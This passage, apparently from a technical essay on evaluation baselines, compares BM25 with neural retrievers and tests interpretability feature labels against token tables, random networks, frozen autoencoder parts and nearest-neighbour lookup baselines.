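The change came from BERT, a transformer network that learns general patterns of language from a large body of text before anyone trains it for a particular task. Akkalyoncu Yilmaz, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Domain Modeling of Sentence-Level Evidence for Document Retrieval*, used it to rerank the top 1,000 documents from BM25 with RM3. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens and most of the documents were longer, so they scored each sentence separately and combined the best few with the baseline's score S_doc:

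S = α · S_doc + (1 − α) · Σ wᵢSᵢ

Sᵢ is the score of the i-th best sentence. They trained BERT on web search queries and then on tweets, and used Robust04's judgments only to set the weights α and wᵢ.

AP rose from 0.2903 to 0.3697, just above the record from 2009. The gain of 0.079 over the baseline was more than six times DRMM's. AP also rose on two newer news collections, from 0.282 to 0.332 and from 0.314 to 0.350. Lin co-authored this paper too, and withdrew the earlier doubts in *The neural hype, justified!* (2021). That article was written for the December 2019 issue of the journal that had published the original essay.

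The strong baselines that had exposed false progress also made this real progress recognizable. The second paper in Lin's essay and the BERT paper each reported a clear gain over their own baselines. Readers could tell that only the BERT paper's gain was real progress because they knew tuned query expansion's score on Robust04 and the highest score reported there.

### What BM25 still matches

BM25 was still useful after BERT and its successors appeared. *BEIR* (Thakur, Reimers and colleagues, 2021) tested nine neural methods on 18 datasets, mostly zero-shot, meaning without training on the dataset being tested. Most of the models were trained on MS MARCO, a large set of web search queries. The scores below are NDCG over the top ten results.

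| Method | MS MARCO | Average change from BM25 on the 18 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.228 | – |
| DPR | 0.177 | −47.7% |
| ANCE | 0.388 | −7.4% |
| TAS-B | 0.408 | −2.8% |
| ColBERT | 0.401 | +2.5% |
| BM25 + cross-encoder | 0.413 | +11% |

The dense retrievers DPR, ANCE and TAS-B encode the query as one vector and each document as another, then rank documents by their similarity to the query. ANCE and TAS-B were trained on MS MARCO, and DPR on other data. ANCE and TAS-B beat BM25 easily on MS MARCO but did worse than it on average on other datasets. Six of the nine neural methods did worse than BM25 on average. The cross-encoder, which reads the query and document together, beat BM25 on 16 of the 18 datasets, but it only reranked the 100 documents that BM25 had found.

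Part of BM25's strength came from incomplete relevance judgments. On TREC-COVID, a collection of papers about the pandemic, assessors had not judged 14.4% of the top-ten results from ANCE, a neural method, compared with 6.4% of BM25's, and the scoring treated all of these as irrelevant. After Thakur and colleagues judged the missing documents, BM25's score rose from 0.656 to 0.668 and ANCE's from 0.654 to 0.735. A test can therefore favor the baseline as well as the method being compared with it.

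By 2026 the best neural retrievers were well ahead of BM25. Velev (2026), in *A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers*, ran 33 retrievers without tuning. On the 14 public BEIR datasets, BM25 averaged 0.427, and 24 of the other 32 methods beat it. The best, NV-Embed-v2, reached 0.612, which gives BM25 a baseline share of 0.70 if the floor is 0. BM25 was the fastest of the 33. Not all of these comparisons are strictly zero-shot, since at least one model, RetroMAE, was tested in a version that had been trained on BEIR datasets. *SQLite is Enough. Lexical, Semantic, and Hybrid Search with scrydb* (2026) reports a smaller test in which Qwen3-Embedding-8B beat BM25 on all eight BEIR datasets, even with its vectors compressed to one bit per dimension.

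The gap is wider where matching a document to a query requires reasoning. On BRIGHT, a benchmark of such queries, BM25 scores 14.5 and recent trained retrievers score between 24 and 29, according to published results collected in *Learning to Retrieve via Reinforcement Learning in Embedding Space* (2026).

BM25 does better in some specialized collections. In *FormBench* (2026), a test on patents for chemical formulations, it scored 0.375, while the best general-purpose embedding model scored 0.232 without further training. The queries were generated from the patent passages, however, which favors word matching. Four commercial models scored below 0.01, low enough to suggest a fault in the setup. In code search, *Embeddings vs. Grep* (2026) found dense retrieval ahead overall but BM25 better on a fifth to a quarter of queries. None of the predictors it tested could identify those queries in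 advance.

Results are mixed for research agents, which are language models that search repeatedly before answering a question. *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research* (2026) found that agents tend to search with keywords and quoted phrases, which suit BM25, but that neural reranking still improved their answers. In *SAGE* (2026), BM25 consistently beat dense retrievers based on language models, whereas the reverse was true on an earlier benchmark, BrowseComp-Plus. One explanation in *SAGE* is that dense retrievers often read only the start of a document, which works better when the answer appears early.

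The BrowseComp-Plus result also depended on a weak baseline. With GPT-5 as the agent, the released systems answered 58.3% of questions correctly using BM25 and 73.0% using a dense retriever. Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*, reached 74.6% with BM25 and the same model. They raised the BM25 parameters k₁ from 0.9 to 25 and b from 0.4 to 1, because the documents average about 5,000 words and the defaults suit shorter texts. With the new k₁, ten occurrences of a word in a document of average length count 7.4 times as much as one, compared with 1.74 times under the default.

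Hsu and colleagues also let the agent browse up to 1,000 results per search instead of five, and gave it a new set of search tools. The dense retriever did not get these changes, so the comparison does not show that BM25 is the better retriever. In a separate test with GPT-5.4 on 100 questions, changing only BM25's k₁ and b parameters raised accuracy from 64% to 82%. They had chosen these settings using questions from the same benchmark, which may have inflated the tuned version's accuracy. They caution that the lesson is "not that BM25 is enough everywhere".

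## Feature labels against token tables, random networks and frozen dictionaries

Researchers have tested feature labels much as they have tested recommenders and search engines. Some compared labels written by language models with simple ones based on word counts, and the language models' labels usually did better, though often not by much. Others ran the whole labeling pipeline on networks with random weights, or on autoencoders with random parts, and got scores close to those from fully trained versions. So a label can accurately describe when a feature is active even if the feature reflects nothing the target model learned.

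### Token tables for neurons

In 2023, Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 label neurons in the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL and compared the labels' simulator scores with those of token lookup tables. In a third method, GPT-4 wrote a label after seeing only the top entries in a neuron's table.

Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe the scores as generally quite low, and lower still in deeper layers. In layer 10, neurons had an average simulator score of 0.147, even on a test that included the passages where they were most active. Bills and colleagues suggested that later layers may be harder to explain. A token table should also get worse with depth, because a neuron in the first layers has little to respond to except the current token, while a later one can respond to whole phrases. The table is therefore a useful filter, since a neuron it predicts badly may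 be doing something more interesting. The OpenAI team used token baselines this way and found, among others, neurons that respond to similes.

The team also defined an ablation score, which has a simple baseline built in. They replaced a neuron's activations with the predicted ones and measured the distance D between the model's new output and its normal output:

ablation score = 1 − D(predicted activations) / D(mean activation)

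Both distances are averages over many texts. The distance in the denominator is measured with the neuron fixed at its overall mean, so a label that predicts no better than that constant scores 0. If the denominator had used the lookup table instead, the score would have directly measured how much a label adds to knowing the token. But the calculation took a lot of compute, and the team mostly reported correlations.

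### Word counts and vocabulary projection

A lookup table predicts activations but does not produce a readable label. In *FADE*, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested two methods that produce such labels with little compute. The first, TF-IDF, takes 15 texts in which the feature is highly active and picks out words that are frequent there and rare elsewhere. It weights words by inverse document frequency, as BM25 does.

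The other method, vocabulary projection, needs no texts. A language model multiplies an activation by the unembedding matrix W_U in its last step to score every token in its vocabulary. Multiplying a feature's decoder direction d by the same matrix gives W_U d, which shows which tokens the feature makes more likely. The ten highest-scoring tokens become the label.

FADE scores labels on four measures:

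- **Clarity:** A language model writes texts that fit the label, and the measure is how well the feature's activations separate them from random texts.
- **Responsiveness:** A language model rates ordinary texts for the labeled concept, and the measure is how well the activations separate texts that clearly contain it from texts that don't.
- **Purity:** This uses the same rated texts, but lowers the score if the feature is also strongly active on texts without the concept.
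- **Faithfulness:** Researchers change the strength of the feature and measure how much more often the concept appears in the model's output.

Puri and colleagues ran their experiments on 1,000 randomly chosen features. They compared the baseline labels with two sets written by language models, one from Neuronpedia and one from their own pipeline.

| Source of the label | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
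|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| Vocabulary projection | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Puri and colleagues' pipeline | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

TF-IDF does about as well as Neuronpedia's labels, scoring higher on responsiveness and lower on purity. The labels from Puri and colleagues' own pipeline are clearly better than both on these measures and on clarity. Against those labels, and with a floor of 0, TF-IDF has a baseline share of 0.74 for clarity and 0.92 for responsiveness. An unrelated label would probably score slightly above 0, and using that score as the floor would lower both shares. On the other hand, Puri and colleagues had used FADE to refine their prompts, and the other labels were not tuned this way. Recommender papers had the same problem with unequal tuning.

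A language model can write worse feature labels than TF-IDF, a method based on word counts. Labels written by Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, scored below TF-IDF on clarity (0.39), responsiveness (0.56) and purity (0.35), partly because the model often failed to follow the required format.

Vocabulary projection has the best faithfulness score, as expected from a method based on a feature's effect on the output. But Puri and colleagues ran the faithfulness test only on features whose labels scored at least 0.5 for both clarity and responsiveness, so the four averages may cover different features.

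Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, found a similar split between inputs and outputs. They asked GPT-4o mini to write a description from the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens in the projection. This version uses a language model, but it replaces the search through a large corpus with a single matrix multiplication.

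In the input test, another model reads the label and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passes if the first five produce the higher average activation. For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, labels based on activating texts passed 85.6% of the time and labels based on the projection passed 71.2%. An arbitrary label should pass about half the time. The projection's baseline share is therefore 0.60, which is its margin above 50% divided by the margin for activating texts.

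In the output test, the researchers amplify the feature while the model writes, and a judge picks which of three sets of texts fits the label, so guessing would be right a third of the time. For SAE features in Gemma 2 2B, labels from the projection passed 56.5% of the time and labels from activating texts 49.2%, a baseline share of about 1.5. The two kinds of label can differ. For example, one feature is active mainly in passages about business and financial competition, but amplifying it makes the model write about war. Labels that drew on both kinds of evidence usually did best on both tests.

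### How much of an autoencoder is a token table

Word counts do well partly because many features are simple. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, estimate that 35% to 45% of the features in a public set of autoencoders for GPT-2 small largely rebuild the activations of common single tokens, and that almost 70% do so for common token pairs.

To find such features, Dooms and Wilhelm ran the model on single tokens alone and recorded which features became active. In layer 8, 76% of features responded to at least one token. For 66% of these, the test correctly predicted at least one token that activates the feature, and for 39% it predicted the top one. A minority of features in this layer did not respond to any of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens. When the researchers examined these features by hand, they found more interesting meanings.

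They think the cause lies in the training data. Some short sequences occur more than a million times as often as others, so an autoencoder can reduce its average error a great deal by memorizing them. Their remedy is to add a token table to the autoencoder:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + … + T(t)

T(t) is a vector stored for the current token t. Its starting value is based on the activation the token produces by itself, and training then adjusts it. The other features no longer need to encode the token and can represent its context.

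With the token table, an autoencoder for GPT-2 small rebuilt activations equally well with about 25% fewer active features. Dooms and Wilhelm also replaced activations in layer 12 of Pythia 1.4B with rebuilt ones. This raised the model's prediction loss by 7.6% with an ordinary autoencoder and 4.5% with one that had a table. In layer 20, the increases were 15.5% and 12.1%. These Pythia autoencoders were trained only briefly, so longer training might change the gap.

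In the new autoencoders for GPT-2 small, fewer than 5% of features responded to any single token. Dooms and Wilhelm rated the complexity of 20 features from each autoencoder, from 1 (a single token) to 5 (deep meaning), without knowing which autoencoder each feature came from. The average rose from 1.7 to 3.0 for one type of autoencoder, though 20 features is a small sample.

The table cannot replace the autoencoder. A blog post on the same work, also called *Tokenized SAEs*, reports that activations usually point in nearly the same direction as those produced by the last few tokens alone. But it also reports that substituting these simpler activations does not preserve the model's accuracy. Activations with similar directions can therefore still differ in ways that affect accuracy.

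A feature that is active on one token is easy to label, and its label is easy to score. If an autoencoder has many such features, its average score can be high even if the labels for its more complex features are poor.

### Networks with random weights

Token tables show how much of a score comes from simple features, and a null model can show whether those features depend on training. Researchers had already used this idea to test saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence a classifier's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced classifiers' trained weights with random ones. Some popular methods still produced nearly the same maps, so those maps could not have been explaining what the classifiers had learned.

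Heap and colleagues applied this check to feature labels. They used the Pythia language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared each trained model with three random versions:

- one with all its weights replaced by matched noise
- one that kept its trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens as they enter the network, and had noise everywhere else
- the original model as it was before any training

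They also wanted a control on which labels should fail, so they kept the trained model but replaced every token's embedding with fresh noise each time the token appeared. As a result, no feature could consistently detect a particular token.

They trained new autoencoders on each version and labeled 100 features from each autoencoder. Their main measure was fuzzing, scored by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the scorer ranks a correctly marked snippet above an incorrectly marked one. Guessing gives 0.5. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the curves for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the noise control was near chance. The baseline share there is close to 1, but there could still be a small difference, because only 100 features were labeled per autoencoder and scores also vary with the choice of pipeline. In the smallest models, the random networks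 scored lower than the trained ones, and the gap narrowed as the models grew.

The labeling score also did not distinguish some poor autoencoders from standard ones. Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders for Pythia 1B with very few features, only four of which could be active at once. These autoencoders reconstructed activations much less accurately than the standard ones, but their features got similar labeling scores. The score fell sharply in later layers when they cut the autoencoder's training data from a billion tokens to a million, so it can detect some faults.

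#### Features for single tokens

Heap and colleagues expected the random networks to have simpler features, and measured this with token entropy. They took the texts where a feature was most active and calculated the share p_t of its total activation that fell on each token t. The entropy is

H = −Σ p_t log p_t

A feature active on only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has 3 bits.

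In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, where one would expect more abstract features. In random networks, entropy was usually lower and did not rise in the same way. Features in random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens, even in deep layers. The noise control had high entropy and low labeling scores because its features activated on many unrelated tokens.

In a fully random version of the largest model, one feature's three strongest examples contain Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. The explainer model described the feature as nouns for people or entities that possess something or have authority over it. A token table would have given the better label, "Stark". Another random feature was active on the word "small", and its label described adjectives of size and the things they apply to. Readers who saw only these labels might think the networks had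 learned something about authority or size.

The trained model also differs from the random networks in how labeling scores vary with entropy. In the random networks, scores generally fell as features became active on a wider range of tokens, but the trained model had some wide-ranging features with accurate labels. A one-word label would not describe these features well, so they are better evidence of learned structure than the average score is.

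#### Structure that comes from the text

A random network may still pass along structure from its input text, in which any particular word or topic is rare. Heap and colleagues give a simple argument for why it would. Suppose an input vector x is a sum of a few active features from a large set, so that x = Dz, where the columns of D are the feature directions and most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

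Wx = (WD)z

Although the directions have changed, z has the same few features active at the same strengths, so an autoencoder may still be able to find them.

Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, so Heap and colleagues passed artificial data and word vectors through small random networks. The outputs were often easier to describe with a few active features than the inputs were. The researchers found some evidence that random networks preserve sparse structure and some evidence that they increase it, but did not settle which effect matters more in language models.

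Labels for such features can be correct, but unless trained networks score higher than random ones, a high average score is not evidence that an autoencoder has found what a model learned.

Heap and colleagues cite two earlier comparisons in which trained networks did better than random ones. In a 2023 study by Bricken and colleagues, labeling scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer transformers, which fits Heap and colleagues' own finding that the gap is larger in small models. In work by Karvonen and colleagues on models trained on chess games, autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in the trained models than in random ones.

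Heap and colleagues suggest that in language, a rare word often corresponds to a specific concept, so a feature that detects the word already looks meaningful. They contrast this with chess, where a useful concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare or tied to any one token. A random network that merely passes on the pattern of its input is therefore less likely to produce a feature for it.

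### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomized parts of the autoencoder instead. They had first tested autoencoders on artificial data made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, all four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore rebuild activations fairly well from the wrong features.

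For real activations, where nobody knows the true features, they built three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder:** Each feature has a random direction that never changes. The encoder still learns when to activate the feature.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** Each direction starts at random and can move during training, but its cosine similarity with the starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above. If a training step takes it too far, the software moves it back to the limit.
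- **Frozen encoder:** The vectors that determine when each feature is active are random and never change. Training sets only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

These results are for one type of autoencoder on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with about 160 features active at a time. Probing measures how well the single most relevant feature classifies texts, for instance by sentiment or topic. Editing measures whether editing features can change one fact in the model's output without changing related facts.

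| Autoencoder | Interpretability | Probing | Editing | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.90 | 0.721 | 0.720 | 0.852 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.87 | 0.659 | 0.728 | 0.785 |
| Frozen decoder | – | 0.692 | 0.554 | 0.570 |
| Frozen encoder | – | 0.638 | 0.641 | 0.475 |

The interpretability score is a language model's accuracy at predicting, from a label, which of 100 texts activate a feature. Half of the texts do, so the floor is 0.5:

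baseline share = (0.87 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.93

Korznikov and colleagues also give the baseline's score as 0.88, which would make the share 0.95. Some of the partly random features even had abstract labels, such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals".

Their abstract reports baseline scores of 0.69 for probing and 0.73 for editing, against 0.72 on both for full autoencoders. The probing score comes from the frozen decoder and the editing score from the soft-frozen decoder, and neither baseline does as well on the other test. With a floor of 0.5, the frozen decoder's baseline share for probing is 0.87 and the soft-frozen decoder's is 0.72. Across three layers from two language models and two types of autoencoder, the best baseline's share for probing ranges from 0.75 to 0.99.

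Editing scores also need a floor. In one example, the aim is to make the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken there. The score averages success in changing the chosen fact and success in preserving the others. An edit that changes nothing would get 0 on the first part and up to 1 on the second, or about 0.5 overall, so a raw score of 0.554 is only slightly better than making no edit. With that floor, the soft-frozen decoder has a share of 1.04, the frozen encoder 0.64 and the frozen decoder 0.25.

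In the other two layers, even the fully trained autoencoders scored only 0.51 to 0.53 for editing, barely better than an edit with no effect. The baselines came close to these scores, but the autoencoders are not a useful standard of comparison in those layers.

### How random the baselines are

The soft-frozen decoder comes closest to the full autoencoder overall, but it is also the least random of the three. Suppose its starting direction s is at right angles to some useful direction u. During training it can move to

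0.8s + 0.6u

A soft-frozen direction can have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and 0.6 with another direction, u. By comparison, the cosine similarity between two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically has a magnitude of about 0.02. A soft-frozen direction can therefore contain a lot of learned information.

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the limit almost certainly prevents any of the 73,728 directions from matching a given true feature exactly, though a direction may be useful without an exact match. They set the limit at 0.8 because ordinary autoencoders seem to stay near their starting directions during much of their early improvement. After 5% of training, one autoencoder explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its directions had moved little.

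Raising the minimum cosine similarity from 0.8 to 0.95 roughly halves the maximum length of the learned part of a direction, to 0.31. With this tighter limit, the probing score fell from 0.659 to 0.637 and the editing score from 0.728 to 0.681. Much of the performance therefore remains when less of each direction can be learned, though this test did not cover interpretability.

A more basic problem with using either decoder baseline to judge labels is that the interpretability test depends on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. Freezing the decoder restricts the direction a feature adds to the rebuilt activation, but the encoder can still learn which texts should activate the feature. The share of 0.93 therefore shows that label scores hardly depend on learned decoder directions, not that a feature with random activations would get an equally good label.

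The frozen encoder is a better test of that, because training can change only how strong the random signal must be before a feature counts as active. About 30% of its features had interpretability scores above 0.7, while the fully trained autoencoder averaged 0.90. That is a lot of random features with reasonably accurate labels, but the result is much weaker than the near tie for the soft-frozen decoder. The features also still read activations from a trained language model, so some of what they detect may be structure that the model learned.

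The fully trained autoencoders also kept a small advantage on the other tests. Korznikov and colleagues compared them with the frozen versions 30 times on each measure, using three training runs of each autoencoder. The fully trained ones were significantly better in 21 of the 30 comparisons for probing, 20 for editing and all 30 for explained variance.

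## Trained explainers against nearest-neighbour lookup

A trained explainer labels a feature from its direction vector alone, whereas the labeling pipelines described so far use texts where the feature is active. It is trained on many features that already have labels, and can then label new ones with little compute. But with enough labeled features to learn from, it could do well just by finding the one most similar to the new feature and repeating its label.

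In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) scored a nearest-neighbour lookup on the same tests as their trained explainer. The explainer beat the lookup on all of them, but on most the lookup got at least three quarters of the explainer's score.

### How a model reads a vector

Li and colleagues ask an explainer model what kind of input activates a feature at a given layer, putting the feature's vector in place of one token's embedding in the question. They fine-tune the explainer to answer with the feature's label. If the explainer differs from the target model in family or size, they also train a linear projection with it to convert the target model's vectors into the explainer's format.

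The target model is Llama-3.1-8B. The training labels come from Neuronpedia and describe SAE features from 31 of the model's layers, about 131,000 per layer. Li and colleagues held out 50 features per layer for testing, or 1,550 in total. GPT-4.1 mini judged how closely each new label matched Neuronpedia's, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same). Li and colleagues also calculated simulator scores, which don't depend on Neuronpedia's label being right.

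Two further tests use vectors unlike those in training. The first uses full activations, which come from the model as it processes web text and usually mix many concepts. The second uses activation differences, which come from subtracting the activation for one sentence from the activation for another, such as "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of". Neither kind of vector has a reference label, so only the simulator can score them.

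### The lookup and its scores

For a new vector v, the lookup takes the inner product with every training feature vᵢ and copies the label of the feature with the largest one:

label(v) = D(argmax ⟨vᵢ, v⟩)

Here D returns the stored label of a training feature. One version searches all layers, and another searches only the layer that v came from.

The other baseline uses no labeled features. *SelfIE* (2024) introduced having a language model interpret its own internal vectors without extra training. In their version, Li and colleagues inserted the vector into an unmodified Llama-3.1-8B and asked the model for the meaning of "the word" at that position. The result depends heavily on the vector's length, so they tried five lengths and kept the best explanation for each vector.

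All scores are multiplied by 100. The 70-billion-parameter Llama appears twice because Li and colleagues trained it once with a projection that started from random values and once with a projection already fitted to align the two models' activations.

| Method | Features, judge | Features, simulator | Full activations | Activation differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
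| Llama-3-8B, trained | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random projection | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, aligned projection | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Lookup, all layers | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
| Lookup, same layer | 53.9 | 29.4 | 40.7 | 28.6 |
| Untrained SelfIE, best of five | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |
| Neuronpedia's labels | 100 | 43.3 | – | – |

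With a floor of zero correlation, the baseline shares for Llama-3.1-8B explaining itself are:

| Baseline | Features | Full activations | Activation differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup, all layers | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Lookup, same layer | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Untrained SelfIE | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.66 |

A floor of zero may be too low, because it assumes that predictions from an unrelated label have no correlation with the true activations. A simulator could, for instance, predict more activity on nouns than on commas whatever the label, and be right more often than not. Scoring labels taken from randomly chosen features would measure the floor directly. Without those scores, a plausible upper guess is about 12, which the weakest trained explainers got on the two harder tests. Raising the floor from zero to 12 lowers the all-layer lookup's share on activation differences from 0.58 to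 0.33, but lowers the same-layer lookup's share only from 0.89 to 0.83.

The all-layer lookup's share in the judge column is 0.77 with a floor of 0, but this column is harder to interpret because the lookup copies Neuronpedia's phrasing and the judge compares against Neuronpedia's labels. Untrained SelfIE lacks this advantage, which probably explains why it scores far below the lookup with the judge but above the all-layer version on every simulator test.

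The labels are also noisy. When Li and colleagues examined 100 explanations that the judge had scored 0, they blamed faulty or ambiguous reference labels for 43.5% of the cases and the judge for 11%. One feature is active on phrases like "rather than", but Neuronpedia's label described technical terms for computational processes. The trained explainer wrote that the feature marks comparisons or contrasts. Across the held-out features, the explainer's labels had slightly higher simulator scores than Neuronpedia's (45.1 against 43.3). A model that only stored its training labels could not correct them in this way, but one that averaged over many noisy labels might.

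On full activations, both versions of the lookup beat Qwen3-8B and both 70B explainers, usually by a wide margin. All three explainers had beaten the lookup on held-out features, so they had evidently learned something that works for SAE features but doesn't carry over to full activations. Testing only on held-out features would not have revealed this.

### How well the lookup was tuned

Li and colleagues hardly tuned the lookup by the standards of the recommender audits. It uses a single neighbour, whereas the auditors tuned the number of neighbours. Several neighbours could vote, or a language model could summarize their labels, though that would make the baseline somewhat less trivial.

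The lookup ranks stored vectors by their raw inner product with the query, which favors longer ones. Suppose the query is v = (1, 0) and the stored features are A = (0.9, 0.1) and B = (2, 2). A points in nearly the same direction as v and has an inner product of 0.9. B is 45 degrees away but has an inner product of 2, so the lookup copies B's label. Dividing by length would fix this. Another problem is that full activations from the same layer tend to share a large common component. Subtracting the layer's average first would remove it and takes almost no computation.

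The lookup's score also depends on which layers it searches. Searching every layer works better for SAE features, probably because similar features recur in neighbouring layers, which also means that a held-out feature may have a near-duplicate in the training data. Searching one layer works much better for activation differences, raising the score from 18.5 to 28.6. An early version of the paper listed both lookups in its main table. The February 2026 version moves the single-layer lookup to an appendix, so the main table now shows a gap of 13.5 points on activation differences, compared with 3.4 for the single-layer lookup.

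Untrained SelfIE got five attempts per vector, while the lookup got one. An equal comparison would use the lookup's five nearest labels and keep the best-scoring one. It would then be fair to give the trained explainer five attempts too, so it isn't clear which way the shares would move.

### Fewer labels

The lookup depends on a large store of labels. Li and colleagues retrained the explainers on smaller sets and reported how much of its final judge score each method kept. With 1,024 labeled features per layer, or 0.8% of the full set, the approximate scores are as follows.

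| Method | Share of its final score | Judge score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 71% | 54 |
| Untrained SelfIE | – | 40 |
| Lookup, all layers | 55% | 32 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 35% | 25 |

The lookup's share falls from 0.77 to 0.60, and it does worse than a model with no training. These results are better evidence of generalization than those on the full set, because the nearest stored feature is now often a poor match, so copying its label helps less.

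In Li and colleagues' results, the explainer with about 1,000 features per layer performs comparably to the lookup with 32,000. This makes it about 32 times more data-efficient, not about a hundred times, as they describe it. The hundredfold figure fits a comparison with the full-size lookup, but there the explainer reaches only 93% of the lookup's score.

### Self-knowledge or similarity

Li and colleagues interpret their results as evidence of privileged access, because Llama-3.1-8B explains its own features better than Qwen3-8B or the much larger Llama does. But Llama-3-8B, a separate model with the same architecture and similar training, explains those features about as well, with a difference of less than one point in every column.

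The two models have similar internal representations. Li and colleagues used a dot-product measure to compare each explainer's activations with the target's on the same text. The similarity was 97% for Llama-3-8B, 85% for the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, 21% for the 70B model with the aligned projection and 0.1% for Qwen. Explainers with more similar activations generally did better. Aligning the 70B model's projection before training also raised its score on full activations from 12.6 to 33.8, although all this taught it about the target was how to translate the target's vectors.

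Results for another target, Gemma-2-9B, support the same conclusion. Its instruction-tuned version got a judge score of 57.1 when explaining it, while Gemma-2-9B got 43.5 when explaining itself. The same-layer lookup got 33.1, which, with a floor of 0, is 76% of the self-explanation score and 58% of the instruction-tuned version's score.

Li and colleagues treat similarity as a measure of privileged access, so part of the disagreement is about words. A model can read vectors more easily when they are in a familiar format. This is useful in practice, but a model closely related to the target offers the same benefit. It gives no reason to think that a model has information about itself that a similar model could not get from the same vectors. Researchers who study introspection also dispute whether models have such information.

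### Predicting the results of interventions

Li and colleagues also trained explainers to predict the results of activation patching experiments on the target model. In these experiments, a researcher runs the model on one sentence, replaces part of its internal state with the state from another sentence, and sees whether the answer changes. For example, the model might be given "Paris is the capital of", followed by a list of possible answers, while one token's activations come from the same prompt about Rome. The explainer receives the sentence, the position, the layers and the inserted activation, and predicts whether the answer will change and what it will be.

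After training, Qwen3-8B predicted 64.0% of its own outcomes exactly, and Llama-3.1-8B predicted 48.6%. The untrained versions scored 5.0% and 3.2%, but they are a weak baseline because they had not been trained on how such experiments usually turn out. Li and colleagues also trained explainers without the inserted activation, which scored 59.9% and 45.2%. With the untrained scores as floors, the baseline share is 0.93 for both models.

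Even without the activation, these explainers did better than the other model did with it. Llama predicted 54.1% of Qwen's outcomes, and Qwen predicted 41.7% of Llama's. At least half of a model's advantage in explaining itself therefore remains when it has no activation to read. This is likely because the correct prediction often includes the target's original answer, which a copy of the target can find by completing the sentence itself.

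An even simpler rule could predict whether patching changes the answer: look up the type of token and the block of layers, and give whichever outcome was more common for that combination in the training data. Patching the last token of the subject ("Paris") in the first eight layers of Llama changed the answer in 449 of 478 test cases, while patching it in the last eight changed it in 21 of 77. Li and colleagues balanced the data to discourage such shortcuts, and changed and unchanged answers are close to even overall, but position and layer still predict most outcomes.

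The paper's appendix lists enough counts to score this rule on Llama's 5,600 test cases. The measure is macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "changed" and "unchanged". Guessing scores about 50.

| Method | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Trained explainer | 77.5 |
| Trained explainer without the activation | 73.9 |
| Most common outcome for the position and layers | 74.1 |
| The same rule, given the other sentence's answer | 82.1 |

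The rule that uses only the text, position and layers has a baseline share of 0.88. The comparison with the last row is unfair because the explainer would have to infer the other sentence's answer from the activation. But it shows that an explainer could beat the trained one by reading only that answer from the activation and consulting a small table. Neither rule predicts the new answer, but one could try giving the original answer when the rule predicts no change and the other sentence's answer when it predicts a change.

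In the other task, the target answers a multiple-choice question that comes with a hint, such as "Hint: B", and the explainer predicts what would happen without the hint. Always predicting "unchanged" would be right for 63% of Llama's 1,395 test questions, and always predicting "changed" would be right for 67% of Qwen's. Macro F1 prevents a constant answer from scoring this well, since either one gets only about 40.

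In the early version of the paper, training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to explain itself lowered its exact matches on this task from 21.0% to 18.2%, and Qwen predicted Llama's outcomes better than Llama did, at 33.1%. The untrained Llama named the right final answer 36.7% of the time, against 24.9% after training, but Li and colleagues found that it was simply naming the hint in 81.9% of cases. The comparison should therefore include an explicit rule that always names the hint.

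A more demanding baseline is to have a language model answer the question with the hint deleted. If that model is the target, the prediction is correct by definition, because Li and colleagues created the reference answers this way. One extra run of the target takes about as much compute as asking an explainer, so a trained explainer for this task would be useful mainly as a test of self-knowledge.

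### Adding one learned vector

Fine-tuning changes millions of weights or more, and it may not need to. Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, left the language model unchanged and trained only a small adapter, which transforms a vector h before it enters the model:

f(h) = αh + b

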